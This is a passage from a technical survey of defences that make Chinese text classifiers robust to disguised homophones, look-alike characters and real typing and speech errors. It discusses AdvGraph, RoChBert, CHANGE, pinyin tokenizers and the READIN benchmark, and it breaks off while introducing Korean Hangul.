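| TextCNN, spam | 92.8% / 92.8% | 63.0% / 91.6% | 76.9% / 42.1% |
| TextCNN, sentiment | 87.4% / 87.2% | 66.9% / 85.7% | 70.3% / 43.0% |
| BiLSTM, spam | 89.3% / 91.4% | 61.8% / 89.8% | 75.7% / 39.2% |
| BiLSTM, sentiment | 85.1% / 86.4% | 62.2% / 83.9% | 75.9% / 40.3% |

AdvGraph raised TextCNN's accuracy on real disguised spam almost to the level of its accuracy on the ordinary test set, without lowering the latter. The graph may not account for all of this gain, because the training data included 50,000 real spam advertisements. Some of these probably contained disguised words, so the classifier may have learned from examples how to use the graph vectors. The disguised test texts were also all spam or all negative, as in TextShield's tests, so these figures don't measure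 over-flagging, or marking harmless text as harmful.

The adaptive attack, TextBugger, queried the complete system and changed at most four words in texts of about 40 characters. AdvGraph lowered the attack's success rate by 27 to 37 percentage points. TextCNN's accuracy on spam under attack was about 54% with AdvGraph and 21% without it. Pycorrector lowered the success rate by only 0.6 to 4.3 points, because the search could fool the corrector as easily as the classifier.

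TextShield was tested under the same four-word limit, but on different data. Its shape and sound vectors alone lowered the attacks' success rate on abusive posts by less than AdvGraph did, while its repair model alone lowered it by more. Similarity vectors seem to protect less well than a model trained to undo the changes.

### RoChBert connects the graph to BERT

*RoChBert*, published in December 2022, came from a team that included members of the AdvGraph and Argot teams. They wanted to protect BERT-style models without new pretraining, and criticized ChineseBERT as slow because it must look up the pinyin and image of every character each time it runs.

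*RoChBert* first rebuilds the graph, because AdvGraph covers only 3,000 characters and its image network is sensitive to layout. The network places 微 close to 徵, since both have three parts side by side, but far from 薇, which is 微 with a component on top, because that component squeezes the other parts into different positions. *RoChBert* gathers candidate pairs from Argot, AdvGraph and StoneSkipping, and scores each pair by combining the image vectors with the longest run of pen strokes the two characters share. It links pairs that score above a threshold.

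The new graph has 7,707 characters and 109,706 links. Of these links, 32,894 mark similar sound and 81,108 mark similar shape, which adds up to more than the total, so about 4,300 pairs must be similar in both ways. The graph has about 14 links per character, compared with 297 in StoneSkipping's graph, so it probably contains far fewer pairs that no reader would find similar.

Node2vec again supplies a vector for each character, and the developers froze these vectors so that fine-tuning could not blur resemblance with meaning. BERT reads the text as usual and produces its last layer of vectors, $H_1$. Separately, a small Transformer layer $T_1$, the kind of layer from which BERT itself consists, processes the text's graph vectors $H_2$. A linear layer compresses the result into one vector for the whole text:

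$$H_3 = W^{\top} T_1(H_2) + b .$$

The system copies $H_3$ once for every position in the text, joins the copies $H_3'$ to BERT's vectors, and passes everything through a second Transformer layer:

$$H_4 = T_2(H_1 \oplus H_3') .$$

A classifier then makes the prediction. Letters, digits, punctuation and rare characters are not in the graph, so matching its vectors to BERT's position by position would leave gaps. Compressing the graph vectors avoids this, but each position then receives a summary of resemblances across the entire text, and the model has to determine which of them concern the character at that position. The model also adds the graph information only after BERT has processed the wrong character through all its layers, whereas ChineseBERT receives shape and sound at the start.

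### Training on the intermediate texts of an attack

RoChBert's other half is a way of producing altered training texts. Ordinary adversarial training runs a search on every training text and keeps only the final versions that fooled the model. Each search may need hundreds of queries, and most of the texts it tries on the way go to waste. RoChBert keeps those from the successful path. The procedure is:

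1. Take a training text, and skip it if the model already gets it wrong.
2. Run the search, and save a copy of the text after every replacement.
3. Stop when the model's answer changes, or when no unaltered word remains.
4. If the answer changed and the share of altered text is below a set limit, add all the saved copies to the new training set with the original label. Otherwise discard them.
5. Go on to the next text until the new set is larger than the original training set, then add the original texts to it.

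Suppose a model is 98% confident that a hotel review is positive, and three successive replacements lower this to 90%, 71% and 44%. Adversarial training would keep only the last altered review, while RoChBert keeps all three. The model still classifies the first two correctly, but with less confidence, so training on them can make it more confident. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which a model is trained on easy examples before hard ones, although RoChBert's algorithm puts all the texts into one set without sorting them.

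RoChBert needed to attack only 1,653 of ChnSentiCorp's 9,600 training reviews with TextBugger, which produced an average of almost six altered texts per attacked review. With PWWS, it needed to attack 2,438.

A lower limit in the fourth step gives more readable texts, but more searches fail to meet it, so the process takes longer. The developers set the limit at 45% for both collections of reviews and at 30% for news and inference between sentences, except for random changes to inference texts, where it was 10%. These limits are high, and a reader may no longer recover the meaning of a text with 45% of its content replaced, in which case the model trains on a label that the text does not support.

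### How well RoChBert worked

The developers attacked each fine-tuned model with PWWS, TextBugger and a baseline that replaces random words. All three used the same lists of sound-alike and look-alike replacements. *RoChBert* reports each success rate twice, once with no limit on the changes and once with at most 20% of the characters altered. The second is more informative, since a search without a limit can go on until little of the original text remains. These are the results for TextBugger against BERT-base, the standard BERT:

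| Task | No limit: BERT | No limit: with RoChBert | At most 20%: BERT | At most 20%: with RoChBert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp (reviews) | 97.45% | 64.45% | 69.26% | 34.92% |
| DMSC (film reviews) | 78.75% | 36.36% | 60.19% | 29.22% |
| THUCNews (news topics) | 58.43% | 9.66% | 43.21% | 9.10% |
| OCNLI (inference), first sentence altered | 65.84% | 48.99% | 35.95% | 24.21% |
| OCNLI, second sentence altered | 98.76% | 97.95% | 47.52% | 36.40% |

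RoChBert did better than ChineseBERT on the first four rows by both measures. It halved the success of the limited attack on reviews and cut it by almost four fifths on news. The abstract gives reductions of 59.43% without a limit and 39.33% with one. These are percentage points from one of 48 combinations of model, task and attack, which tested a BERT trained on extra data against TextBugger on film reviews.

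The second sentence of an inference pair was much harder to protect. It averages only 11 characters, so two changes nearly use up the 20% limit, and a single wrong character can turn a contradiction into something else. Without a limit, the search succeeded almost every time, and PWWS did slightly better against the defended BERT-base (97.83%) than against the plain one (94.77%).

RoChBert also did not help consistently against random replacements. For BERT-base on film reviews, their success rate within the 20% limit rose from 7.66% to 10.13% with RoChBert. These rates are low with or without the defence, so they matter little, but training on alterations found by search did not make the model better at handling every kind of noise.

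### Transfer from one attack to another

In most of these tests, the model had trained on texts generated by the same attack method later used against it. To see whether the protection extends to a different method, the developers trained BERT-base on texts from TextBugger and attacked it with PWWS. In each cell, the first figure is the success rate with no limit on altered characters, and the second is the rate with at most 20% of the characters altered.

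| Task | No defence | Trained on PWWS texts | Trained on TextBugger texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp | 83.62% / 67.66% | 65.18% / 31.63% | 64.87% / 28.06% |
| DMSC | 76.70% / 61.06% | 68.67% / 46.70% | 63.20% / 27.27% |
| THUCNews | 81.31% / 25.64% | 66.35% / 5.11% | 81.08% / 6.95% |
| OCNLI, first sentence | 58.68% / 42.29% | 43.58% / 29.73% | 43.80% / 30.55% |

Within the 20% limit, the protection carried over almost completely from one attack to another. On both sets of reviews, training on TextBugger's texts protected better against PWWS than training on PWWS's own texts.

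The exception is the test on news articles with no limit on how many characters an attack could replace, and it casts doubt on one of RoChBert's best results. TextBugger fooled the model trained on its texts only 9.66% of the time, but PWWS fooled that model as often as it fooled an undefended one. Both searches choose from the same replacements, so harmful combinations existed for most of the articles and TextBugger did not find them. Its low success rate therefore reflects the limits of its search more than the model's robustness. However, PWWS had to replace about 62% of the characters on average to succeed, and few readers would understand such an article.

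*RoChBert* calls PWWS in this test an "unknown attack", but only the order in which PWWS tries words was new to the model; it had already seen the replacements. A harder test would have used characters missing from both the graph and the training texts. The developers left out character splitting, inserted symbols and synonyms, and argued that simple rules can filter most such changes. In TextShield's collection of real posts, though, inserted symbols and words converted to pinyin were the most common disguises. RoChBert's tests included no texts disguised by people. In August 2024 the project's public page still had only a promise to release the code, which makes the results hard to check.

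### The cost on unaltered text

*RoChBert* reports gains "without sacrificing accuracy on benign texts". This is true for the reviews and news, where BERT-base's clean accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points, but not for inference. With altered first sentences from PWWS, accuracy on OCNLI fell from 71.57% to 67.76%, and with those from TextBugger it fell to 67.34%. Three other models lost 2.2 to 3.1 points in the same way. With randomly changed texts, BERT-base lost only 1.3 points.

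Sentence length may also explain this. The first sentence of a pair has about 24 characters, and training altered up to 30% of characters, so as many as seven could be wrong. A hotel review of 108 characters usually contains other evidence for its verdict, but the relation between two short sentences often depends on one word. If that word becomes unrecognisable, training on the original label teaches the model something false.

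RoChBert was still more accurate on this task under attack. For TextBugger with the 20% limit, accuracy is about 46% for plain BERT-base and 51% with RoChBert. Whether a gain of five points on attacked text is worth a loss of four on ordinary text depends on how much of the text is attacked, which in most uses is very little.

### Separating the graph, the altered texts and the fusion

One comparison adds the parts of RoChBert step by step, using BERT-base on film reviews attacked with TextBugger. "Simple joining" means attaching the graph vectors to BERT's output without the final Transformer layer. The last column combines clean accuracy with the success rate of the limited attack.

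| Version | Clean accuracy | Success, no limit | Success, at most 20% | Accuracy under limited attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.02% | 78.75% | 60.19% | 37% |
| Graph, simple joining | 93.05% | 71.53% | 50.32% | 46% |
| Altered texts only | 93.85% | 68.01% | 48.01% | 49% |
| Graph and altered texts, simple joining | 94.15% | 73.16% | 19.36% | 76% |
| Complete RoChBert | 92.75% | 36.36% | 29.22% | 66% |

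The graph alone lowers the limited attack's success rate by 10 points and the altered texts alone lower it by 12, but together they lower it by 41. As with ChineseBERT, a model trained only on correct text gains little from information about resemblance, so it needs altered texts to learn to use it. The graph lets the model apply what it learns from one substitution to others that were not in its training data.

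The extra fusion layer halves the success rate of the unlimited attack, but under the 20% limit it does worse than simple joining, and its clean accuracy is also lower. The developers chose the complete version because both of its attack success rates are fairly low. For a filter whose input has to remain readable, the simpler version looks better. The table covers only one model on one task, which isn't enough to conclude that the fusion layer is useless, but it gives little support for using it.

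A second comparison, on ChnSentiCorp, was between RoChBert and ordinary adversarial training with all 9,600 reviews. Within the 20% limit, TextBugger succeeded on 64.09% of texts after adversarial training and on 34.92% with RoChBert. For PWWS, the rates were 50.27% and 31.63%. RoChBert's training used attacks on far fewer reviews. But RoChBert also had the graph, and the developers did not test a version with the graph and only final texts, so the comparison does not show how much the intermediate texts contributed.

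### CHANGE writes the candidates into the input

AdvGraph and RoChBert give the model vectors that it must learn to use. CHANGE, by Xiong and colleagues (2024), instead adds the possible original characters to the text, where a pretrained model can process them like any others. Its graph records which two characters are linked and whether the link is similar pronunciation, similar appearance, or replacement of a character by its pinyin.

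One of their examples is 您有筷递超时未取, a notice that a parcel is overdue for collection. It replaces the 快 in 快递 ("express delivery") with 筷 ("chopstick"), which is also pronounced *kuài*. CHANGE handles the sentence in three steps.

The system first uses a language model to estimate how probable each character is in its context, and flags a fixed percentage of characters with the lowest probabilities as suspicious. Here 筷 should be among them. It then looks up each suspicious character in the graph and appends the possible originals to the end of the sentence, each between two markers that name the type of link. For 筷, the candidates include 快 and 块 ("piece"), both marked as similar in sound.

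The appended characters could confuse the model because they do not form a sentence and there may be many of them. The third step therefore restricts attention, the mechanism that lets each position in a BERT-style model use information from other positions. Characters in the original sentence can exchange information as usual, but an appended candidate can do so only with the suspicious character it might replace. 快 thus exchanges information with the rest of the sentence only through 筷, whose vector also reflects the neighbouring 递.

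CHANGE leaves the text as it is and offers several readings, so a poor candidate does less damage than it would in a spelling corrector, which commits to one replacement and passes only that to the classifier. However, CHANGE also selects suspicious characters in sentences that contain no errors, and the model has to learn to ignore those suggestions.

Fine-tuning alone teaches the model this only indirectly, through the label of the whole text. Xiong and colleagues therefore add a short stage of further pretraining on text that they altered with the graph, so the right answers are known. The model learns to identify the altered characters, to fill in a hidden marker for the type of link, and to fill in a hidden character in the appended part, which may contain false candidates as well as the true one.

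This stage is short and starts from an existing model. The main runs took 100,000 steps on about 13 GB of text, using eight graphics processors. In a separate trial, ten hours of training on 12 GB gave most of the benefit. CHANGE is therefore a compromise between RoChBert, which needs only fine-tuning, and RoCBert.

### What CHANGE gained

Xiong and colleagues tested BERT-wwm (a Chinese BERT pretrained by hiding whole words), MacBERT and RoCBert. Each cell gives three F1 scores, first for the model alone, then with the graph added during fine-tuning, and then with the extra pretraining as well.

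| Task and model | Alterations from CHANGE's own graph | Argot |
|---|---|---|
| TNEWS (news topics), BERT-wwm | 50.68 / 51.84 / 53.91 | 49.63 / 50.94 / 52.87 |
| TNEWS, MacBERT | 52.34 / 53.49 / 55.37 | 51.54 / 52.62 / 54.22 |
| TNEWS, RoCBert | 54.88 / 55.74 / 56.94 | 51.83 / 52.84 / 54.22 |
| AFQMC (matching questions), BERT-wwm | 64.38 / 65.83 / 67.96 | 59.43 / 60.84 / 62.71 |
| AFQMC, MacBERT | 66.75 / 67.67 / 68.99 | 61.50 / 62.40 / 64.20 |
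| AFQMC, RoCBert | 67.11 / 67.68 / 69.05 | 62.07 / 62.18 / 63.03 |

Under Argot, the full method adds 2.5 points on average, more than the 1.03 in the paper's summary. Adding the graph in fine-tuning accounts for about 1.0 of this, so the extra pretraining contributes more than the graph alone. Leaving out any one of the three training tasks lowers scores under Argot by 0.3 to 1.5 points, and no single task matters most for all three models. On unaltered text, the scores of BERT-wwm and RoCBert rose or fell by less than a point.

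The left-hand column overstates how well the method works, because CHANGE and the test use the same graph, so the correct character is always in it. BERT-wwm with CHANGE scored 53.91 on these altered news titles, almost the same as its 54.28 on the originals. Argot is a better test of unfamiliar alterations. On question matching, BERT-wwm under Argot scored 9.5 points below its clean score without CHANGE and 6.8 points below with it. Argot can also split and shuffle characters, which the graph does not cover. Even this test was probably milder than an attack that searched for alterations that fool CHANGE itself.

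MacBERT with CHANGE scored higher under Argot than RoCBert without it on both tasks, so a short extra training run on an ordinary model worked at least as well here as pretraining from scratch on altered text. Adding CHANGE also improved RoCBert, though by less than a point on question matching.

CHANGE raised F1 on the human-disguised chat messages by 3.2 points for BERT-wwm (from 82.76 to 85.93), 2.3 for MacBERT and 1.7 for RoCBert. The test set had about 400 messages, half of them harmful, so with CHANGE, BERT-wwm caught roughly seven more harmful messages and raised seven fewer false alarms. Even the best combination, RoCBert with CHANGE, still marked about a quarter of the normal messages as harmful.

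### A graph without any training

*Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) requires no training. It restores disguised words by combining a graph of homophones, a list of abusive words and an existing language model. The graph links characters that have the same toneless pinyin, including any alternative pronunciations, and characters whose sounds are commonly confused in dialects. It therefore links 男 (*nán*, "male") and 蓝 (*lán*, "blue"), a pair that AdvGraph's rule misses.

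The program compares every stretch of the text with the listed words of the same length and records a match if each pair of characters is linked. This finds nearly every homophone disguise of a listed word, but also many unrelated words. For example, 干净 (*gān jìng*, "clean") matches 杠精 (*gàng jīng*), slang for someone who argues about everything. All dense graphs have this problem, and here only context can solve it.

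The language model decides by comparing two probabilities. If $X$ is the text as written and $X'$ the same text with the listed word $l$ in place of the matching word $w$, then

$$\log P(w\mid\text{context})-\log P(l\mid\text{context})=\log P(X)-\log P(X').$$

The two sides are equal because the context has the same probability in both cases, so it cancels out. A left-to-right model can therefore take the whole sentence into account by scoring both versions in full. The program makes the replacement where the listed word has the greatest advantage, recalculates the rest, and repeats until no replacement makes the text more probable. For example, "clean" should stay unchanged in a sentence about a hotel room, because "argumentative person" would make no sense there.

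Ma and colleagues report F1 scores up to 71% higher than those of the best competing method, in a comparison that included spelling correctors and prompted language models. The method needs no altered training texts, so it cannot overfit to a particular attack. However, it can restore only words on its list, which someone has to keep up to date, and it restores them only from homophones, so it misses look-alikes and split characters.

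## Typing and speech errors, 2021 to 2023

Many wrong characters in Chinese text are ordinary typing or speech recognition errors. They are not meant to disguise anything or chosen to do the most damage, but they can fall on any word, and a customer who makes one still expects an answer. To handle such errors, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and their colleagues designed a tokenizer that gives homophones the same code. They also built READIN, a test that uses mistakes people made while typing and speaking.

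### Giving homophones the same code

ChineseBERT adds pinyin to each character's vector. In *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead use a tokenizer that replaces each character with a short code for its pronunciation or shape. A standard program then builds the vocabulary from strings that occur often in the coded text, so a token may be part of a character's code, a whole character or a common word.

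The shape codes record either a character's pen strokes or its components, as in Wubi, a system for typing characters by their parts. A pronunciation code consists of the pinyin with its tone, a number that distinguishes the character from its homophones, and a # to mark the end. For example, in the journal version, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give 魅 (*mèi*) the number 24. They also trained a variant without the numbers, which gives homophones identical codes.

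Someone typing 我没有异议 (*wǒ méi yǒu yì yì*, "I have no objection") may enter "yi yi" and pick 意义 ("meaning") from the keyboard's list instead of 异议 ("objection"). All four characters in these two words are pronounced *yì*.

| Input to the model | 异议 ("objection") | 意义 ("meaning") |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 异 议 | 意 义 |
| Pinyin with numbers | yì1# yì2# | yì3# yì4# |
| Pinyin without numbers | yì# yì# | yì# yì# |

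In the last row, the mistake disappears before the text reaches the model. The model receives the same input for both sentences, so it needs no altered training text.

The variant appears to keep the tones, since Si and colleagues describe it as leaving out only the numbers. If so, it does not cover every typing error. People type pinyin without tones, so the list for "yi yi" also contains 依依 (*yī yī*, "reluctant to part"), which would still have a different code.

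### What the shared code costs

A model that cannot tell 意义 ("meaning") from 异议 ("objection") has to work out from the rest of the sentence which one the writer means, even when the word is typed correctly. Zheng and Zhou found that about 40,000 entries in their Chinese vocabulary had a counterpart in their pinyin vocabulary, and that about a fifth of these shared that counterpart with at least one other entry, even with tone marks. One pinyin spelling stood for 41 different entries. Some of the merged words are close in meaning, such as "his", "her" and "its", but *qí shì* can be either 骑士 ("knight") or 歧视 ("discrimination").

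They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each step. Per original character, it was 9.14 for the model trained on characters and 10.53 for the one trained on pinyin with the same amount of computation. Pinyin carries less information than characters, so a perfect model's perplexity would be no higher on pinyin. The higher figure therefore means these small models learned pinyin text less well.

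The loss was much smaller in tests by Si and colleagues, who pretrained BERT-style models with different tokenizers on the same 2.3 GB of text from Baidu's online encyclopedia. On unaltered text, the variant without numbers scored 63.28% on classifying news topics, compared with 64.10% for an ordinary character tokenizer. It was half a point behind on inference between sentences and half a point ahead on C3, a multiple-choice reading test. The loss may have been small because a model can often identify a headline's topic without resolving every word. Generating text would be harder, because output such as *yì yì* does not specify which characters to print.

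The versions that keep every character distinct did not lower average scores. Over ten tasks, pinyin with numbers averaged 71.42 and Wubi 71.36, while the character tokenizer averaged 70.75. The sound and shape information in the codes contributed little to this result. When Si and colleagues gave each character a random five-digit code, the average over seven tasks was 69.95, against 70.16 for pinyin.

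The codes shortened the model's input. A few code fragments can spell thousands of rare characters, which leaves room in the vocabulary for whole words. Descriptions of mobile apps shrank from an average of 289 tokens to 185 with numbered pinyin and 175 without the numbers, and fine-tuning on them took about 30% less time.

### Homophone errors made by a program

To test robustness, Si and colleagues replaced a fixed share of the characters in the test texts with randomly chosen homophones. The models had trained only on correct text.

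| Task | Characters replaced | Character tokenizer | Pinyin with numbers | Pinyin without numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (TNEWS) | None | 64.10 | 63.68 | 63.28 |
| | 15% | 58.96 | 56.67 | 63.28 |
| | 30% | 38.33 | 30.71 | 63.28 |
| Inference (OCNLI) | None | 68.37 | 67.70 | 67.91 |
| | 15% | 56.85 | 54.39 | 67.91 |
| | 30% | 40.48 | 40.24 | 67.91 |

The last column is constant because the input doesn't change. This confirms that the encoding works as designed, but doesn't show how it handles errors it wasn't designed for, such as near-homophones, dropped characters or mistakes in the pinyin.

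The numbered version contains the pronunciation of every character, and 异 and 意 have almost the same code. Yet it did worse than the character tokenizer on all three tasks tested, at every rate up to 30%. A changed number may alter how the tokenizer divides the neighbouring text, which would add to the damage. As with ChineseBERT, including pinyin in the input did not make the model rely on it.

### How READIN collected real mistakes

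Random replacement only roughly imitates the errors people make. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *READIN*, had people re-enter existing test questions by keyboard and by voice, and kept the resulting text, including any errors.

Three people typed each sentence, each using a different pinyin keyboard program (Microsoft, QQ or Sogou), because the programs suggest different words and order them differently. They had to type at about 40 characters a minute and could not go back to correct anything. For speech, the team recruited ten people aged 32 to 64 from several dialect regions and asked them to speak Mandarin in their own accents. Three speakers recorded each sentence on their phones with ordinary background noise, and a commercial program from the Chinese company iFlytek transcribed the recordings.

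One question, about the consumer credit service Huabei, was 花呗怎么不能提额了 ("Why can't I raise my limit on Huabei?"). The typed version has 贴 (*tiē*, "paste") in place of 提额 (*tí é*, "raise the limit") because the letters of *ti e* run together as *tie*. In the spoken version, an accent with different tones turned 花 (*huā*) into 画 (*huà*) and 额 into 饿 (*è*, "hungry").

The team examined 240 typed sentences to see where the errors came from. Typists entered the right pinyin but chose the wrong word in 56% of cases, and entered the wrong pinyin in 44%. They abbreviated the pinyin in 31% of cases, which produces errors that no list of homophones contains. For example, one typed "yjl" for 要尽力 (*yào jìn lì*, "must do our best") and got 药剂量 (*yào jì liàng*, "dose of medicine").

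READIN covers four tasks: deciding whether two customer questions mean the same, answering questions about a passage, turning a question into a database query, and translating news into English. Every item has three typed and three spoken versions, and the benchmark scores them in two ways. If $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ are a model's scores on the three versions of item $i$, and there are $N$ items, then

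$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{a_i+b_i+c_i}{3},\qquad \text{worst}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\min\{a_i,b_i,c_i\}.$$

A model that answers two of the three versions of a question correctly scores 0.67 on that question under the average measure and 0 under the worst-case measure. The overall worst-case score is the share of questions that the model gets right no matter who enters them. This measure is still far less demanding than an attack, which may try hundreds of versions.

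### How far the models fell

Si and colleagues trained the models on clean text and tested them on the re-entered questions. The first three rows show results for a Chinese RoBERTa. The query model is DG-SQL. The translation model is mBART50, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Task | Clean | Keyboard, average | Keyboard, worst | Speech, average | Speech, worst |
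|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question pairs with the same meaning | 78.92 | 42.75 | 15.17 | 27.75 | 5.68 |
| Question pairs with different meanings | 65.75 | 81.87 | 65.85 | 87.80 | 73.81 |
| Reading comprehension, exact answers | 69.78 | 60.84 | 46.69 | 55.97 | 40.73 |
| Database queries, exact match | 44.87 | 28.85 | 11.99 | 33.40 | 24.18 |
| Translation, BLEU | 23.19 | 16.35 | 9.37 | 16.74 | 10.82 |

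The large drop in the first row is partly offset by the second, where the model became better at recognising different questions. Si and colleagues explain that the model had learned to treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning. Errors in either question leave fewer words in common, so the model answers "different" more often, whether or not that is correct. If both kinds of pair count equally, accuracy falls from 72.3% to 62.3% with typing errors and to 57.8% with speech errors, which is still a large loss but far smaller than the one in the first row.

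Reading comprehension was less affected, probably because the team altered only the question and left the passage clean. Speech did more harm than typing on the customer questions and in reading comprehension, and it also produced more wrong characters in both. In the customer questions, the number of changes needed to restore the original was 18.8% of its length for typing and 30.9% for speech. Typing did more harm on the database questions, where the figures were 17.4% for typing and 13.3% for speech. Translation was an exception, because speech produced more wrong characters (21.6%, compared with 17.7% for typing) but the model scored slightly lower on the typed sentences.

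These error rates are much higher than in ordinary writing, as expected when people type against a clock and may not correct themselves. Hu, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *CSCD-NS*, looked for spelling errors in more than 8 million sentences from the Chinese social network Weibo. A detection program judged 91.2% of the sentences correct, and of the remaining sentences that people then checked, 46% contained an error. Allowing for the few errors the program missed, this implies that about one sentence in twenty had a spelling error, and most of those had only one. READIN is therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer.

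### What the remedies recovered

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on READIN: adding altered text to the training data, running a commercial spelling corrector first, and using the pinyin tokenizer.

The altered text was a second copy of the training data with random homophones substituted in. Training on it raised RoBERTa's average score on question pairs with the same meaning from 42.75 to 48.31 for typing errors and from 27.75 to 39.76 for speech errors, but lowered its accuracy on pairs with different meanings. When both kinds of pairs are weighted equally, RoBERTa gained 0.1 points for typing and 1.2 for speech, while MacBERT gained 1.3 and 3.3. Most of the apparent recovery comes from the models answering "same" more often, and only a little from handling wrong characters better.

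Training on altered text lowered RoBERTa's reading comprehension score by more than ten points on clean questions (from 69.78 to 59.30) and by almost eight on typed ones. The task requires the model to find an exact stretch of the passage, and random homophones may have corrupted many of the words it needed to match.

The spelling corrector raised scores slightly, from 28.85 to 30.24 on typed database questions and from 16.35 to 17.59 on typed news sentences. It lowered RoBERTa's score to 39.96 on typed question pairs with the same meaning. On reading comprehension, RoBERTa's scores were the same to two decimals with and without the corrector, so it probably changed almost nothing there.

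Si and colleagues tested the pinyin tokenizer only on question pairs with the same meaning:

| Tokenizer and training | Clean | Keyboard, average | Speech, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sub-word tokenizer | 75.81 | 49.63 | 42.21 |
| Ordinary, with altered text | 69.76 | 49.39 | 46.35 |
| Pinyin tokenizer | 73.99 | 50.88 | 45.24 |
| Pinyin tokenizer, with altered text | 73.73 | 54.16 | 52.93 |

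The pinyin tokenizer alone recovers only one to three points, although it scored perfectly on artificial homophones. Combined with training on altered text, it recovers 4.5 points on typing errors and 10.7 on speech errors, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean questions. RoChBert's graph also helped far more once the model had trained on altered text. However, some of the gain on typing and speech errors may again come from the model answering "same" more often, which can't be checked without scores for pairs with different meanings.

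It is also unclear which pinyin tokenizer this was. *READIN* uses the name of the numbered version but calls it robust to homophones, which is true only of the variant without numbers. The results suggest it was the numbered version. In the variant without numbers, homophones share a code, so replacing characters with exact homophones would only have duplicated the training data and could hardly have raised the speech score by almost eight points. If the paper used the numbered version, the variant that ignores homophone errors has never been tested on READIN's real ones.

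### People's errors and random homophones

Training on random homophones gave weak results, so Si and colleagues' test of how well they imitate real errors is relevant. They showed two people 160 pairs of sentences for each input method. One sentence in each pair had errors from READIN and the other had random homophones. Asked which was more likely to occur in real use, the judges chose the READIN sentence 87.5% of the time for typing and 86.3% for speech.

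Random and typed errors differ mostly in whether a single character or a whole word is replaced. A program that picks homophones at random may turn 病毒 (*bìng dú*, "virus") into 病独, which is not a word. A keyboard program is unlikely to suggest 病独, because it ranks whole words by how well they fit. People who choose the wrong suggestion usually end up with another real word, such as 历程 (*lì chéng*, "course of events") for 里程 (*lǐ chéng*, "mileage"). In the Weibo sentences, Hu and colleagues found that 49.4% of errors were valid words, compared with an average of 23.3% in three older collections of learners' essays. Over 97% of the Weibo errors sounded the same or nearly the same as the correct text. Random homophones reproduce this similarity in sound, but not the tendency to form valid words.

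Hu and colleagues at WeChat AI used this to produce better training errors. Their program enters the beginning of a correct sentence into Google's pinyin keyboard, then the pinyin of the next word, sometimes with a mistake. It takes the keyboard's first suggestion unless that is the correct word, in which case it takes the second or third. A language model then discards sentences that read too well to contain an error. For 适中的 (*shì zhōng de*, "moderate"), this method produced 始终的 (*shǐ zhōng de*), which contains the word for "always". A list of similar characters produced 誓中的, which contains no such word.

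One study compared three sources of artificial errors by training BERT as a spelling corrector, starting from the same correct sentences, about 271,000 of them. The scores are F1 for corrected characters on the Weibo test set.

| Source of artificial errors | Artificial errors only | Artificial, then real errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.75 |
| Lists of similar characters | 19.57 | 64.53 |
| Speech recognition | 42.22 | 68.44 |
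| Simulated keyboard | 46.71 | 70.41 |

Training on errors from lists of similar characters gave a slightly lower score than training with no artificial errors. Training on about 2 million simulated keyboard errors raised the score to 75.63. The comparison favours the simulated keyboard somewhat, because Hu and colleagues set its mix of error types to match their own Weibo collection. It also concerns spelling correction, and a classifier might be less sensitive to the source of its training errors. Still, the result may explain why random homophones helped so little on READIN, and it suggests that anyone training a model for ordinary users should generate errors with a simulated keyboard.

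### Newer models

Hu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with ten examples in the prompt. The models scored 52.63 and 54.57 respectively, well below the fine-tuned BERT. Part of the gap came from the task's rules, which require a correction to have the same length as the original and a similar sound. About 82% of ChatGPT's changes altered the length, and some of these were reasonable rewordings.

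Those results are out of date. In May 2026, Zou, Lee and colleagues reported in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Chinese and Japanese IMEs* that the best large models clearly outperform traditional systems, both at turning pinyin into characters and at correcting complex typing errors, although the more accurate models need more computation. Smaller fine-tuned models have also improved. *ChineseErrorCorrector3-4B* (2025) describes a corrector built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The corrector scored 63.40 on a standard set of learners' errors, where ERNIE, a BERT-style model, scored 83.83. On two specialised collections it scored 93.60 and 98.64, while ERNIE scored 33.57 and 13.18, so the older correctors had evidently adapted to one kind of error.

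Speech errors remain harder to handle. In *ASR-EC Benchmark*, Wei and Wang (2024) found that prompting a large model to correct Chinese transcripts was ineffective, and that giving it the audio as well worked best. The audio contains tones and sounds that the transcript may have lost. *VocalBench-zh* (2025) compared 14 Mandarin voice systems and found that all but one of the models that process speech directly were more robust to poor sound than a system that transcribes speech before answering.

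Accent and age still strongly affect speech recognition. In *Back to Basics* (2026), the recognition program Whisper Large V3 had error rates of 34% to 51% for accented and older speakers of Chinese, but no more than 4.1% for the same groups in English. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, made the fewest errors on such Chinese speech.

These tests measure correction, transcription or spoken conversation. READIN measured how much a typing error in a question lowered the quality of answers from the models of its time, but these tests do not measure this for current models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (October 2026) still cites READIN as the benchmark for Chinese input errors.

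## Korean, Tibetan, Japanese, Arabic and Indic scripts

Writers in other scripts also make typing errors and disguise words, and many of the Chinese remedies have counterparts in these scripts. The details differ because most of these scripts use letters for sounds, so an alteration can change one letter and leave the rest of a syllable intact. Training on altered text has worked well in Korean. The Tibetan studies described here measure the problem but do not train models to withstand it. The evidence for Arabic and Indic scripts comes mainly from models that read text as images, which need no list of similar characters.

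### Korean syllables and their letters

The letters of the Korean alphabet, Hangul, are called jamo. Writers arrange them in square blocks, one for each syllable. The word for the Korean language, 한국어 (*hangugeo*), has three blocks. The first, 한 (*han*), contains the initial consonant ㅎ (*h*), the vowel ㅏ (*a*) and the final consonant ㄴ (*n*). Every block has an initial and a vowel, but the final is optional.

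Unicode gives each of the 11,172 possible modern blocks its own number, so a model that receives whole syllables does not receive their letters. Unlike the numbers of Chinese characters, however, these numbers follow a rule. There are 19 initials, 21 vowels and 28 finals (counting "no final" as one of them), each numbered from 0, and

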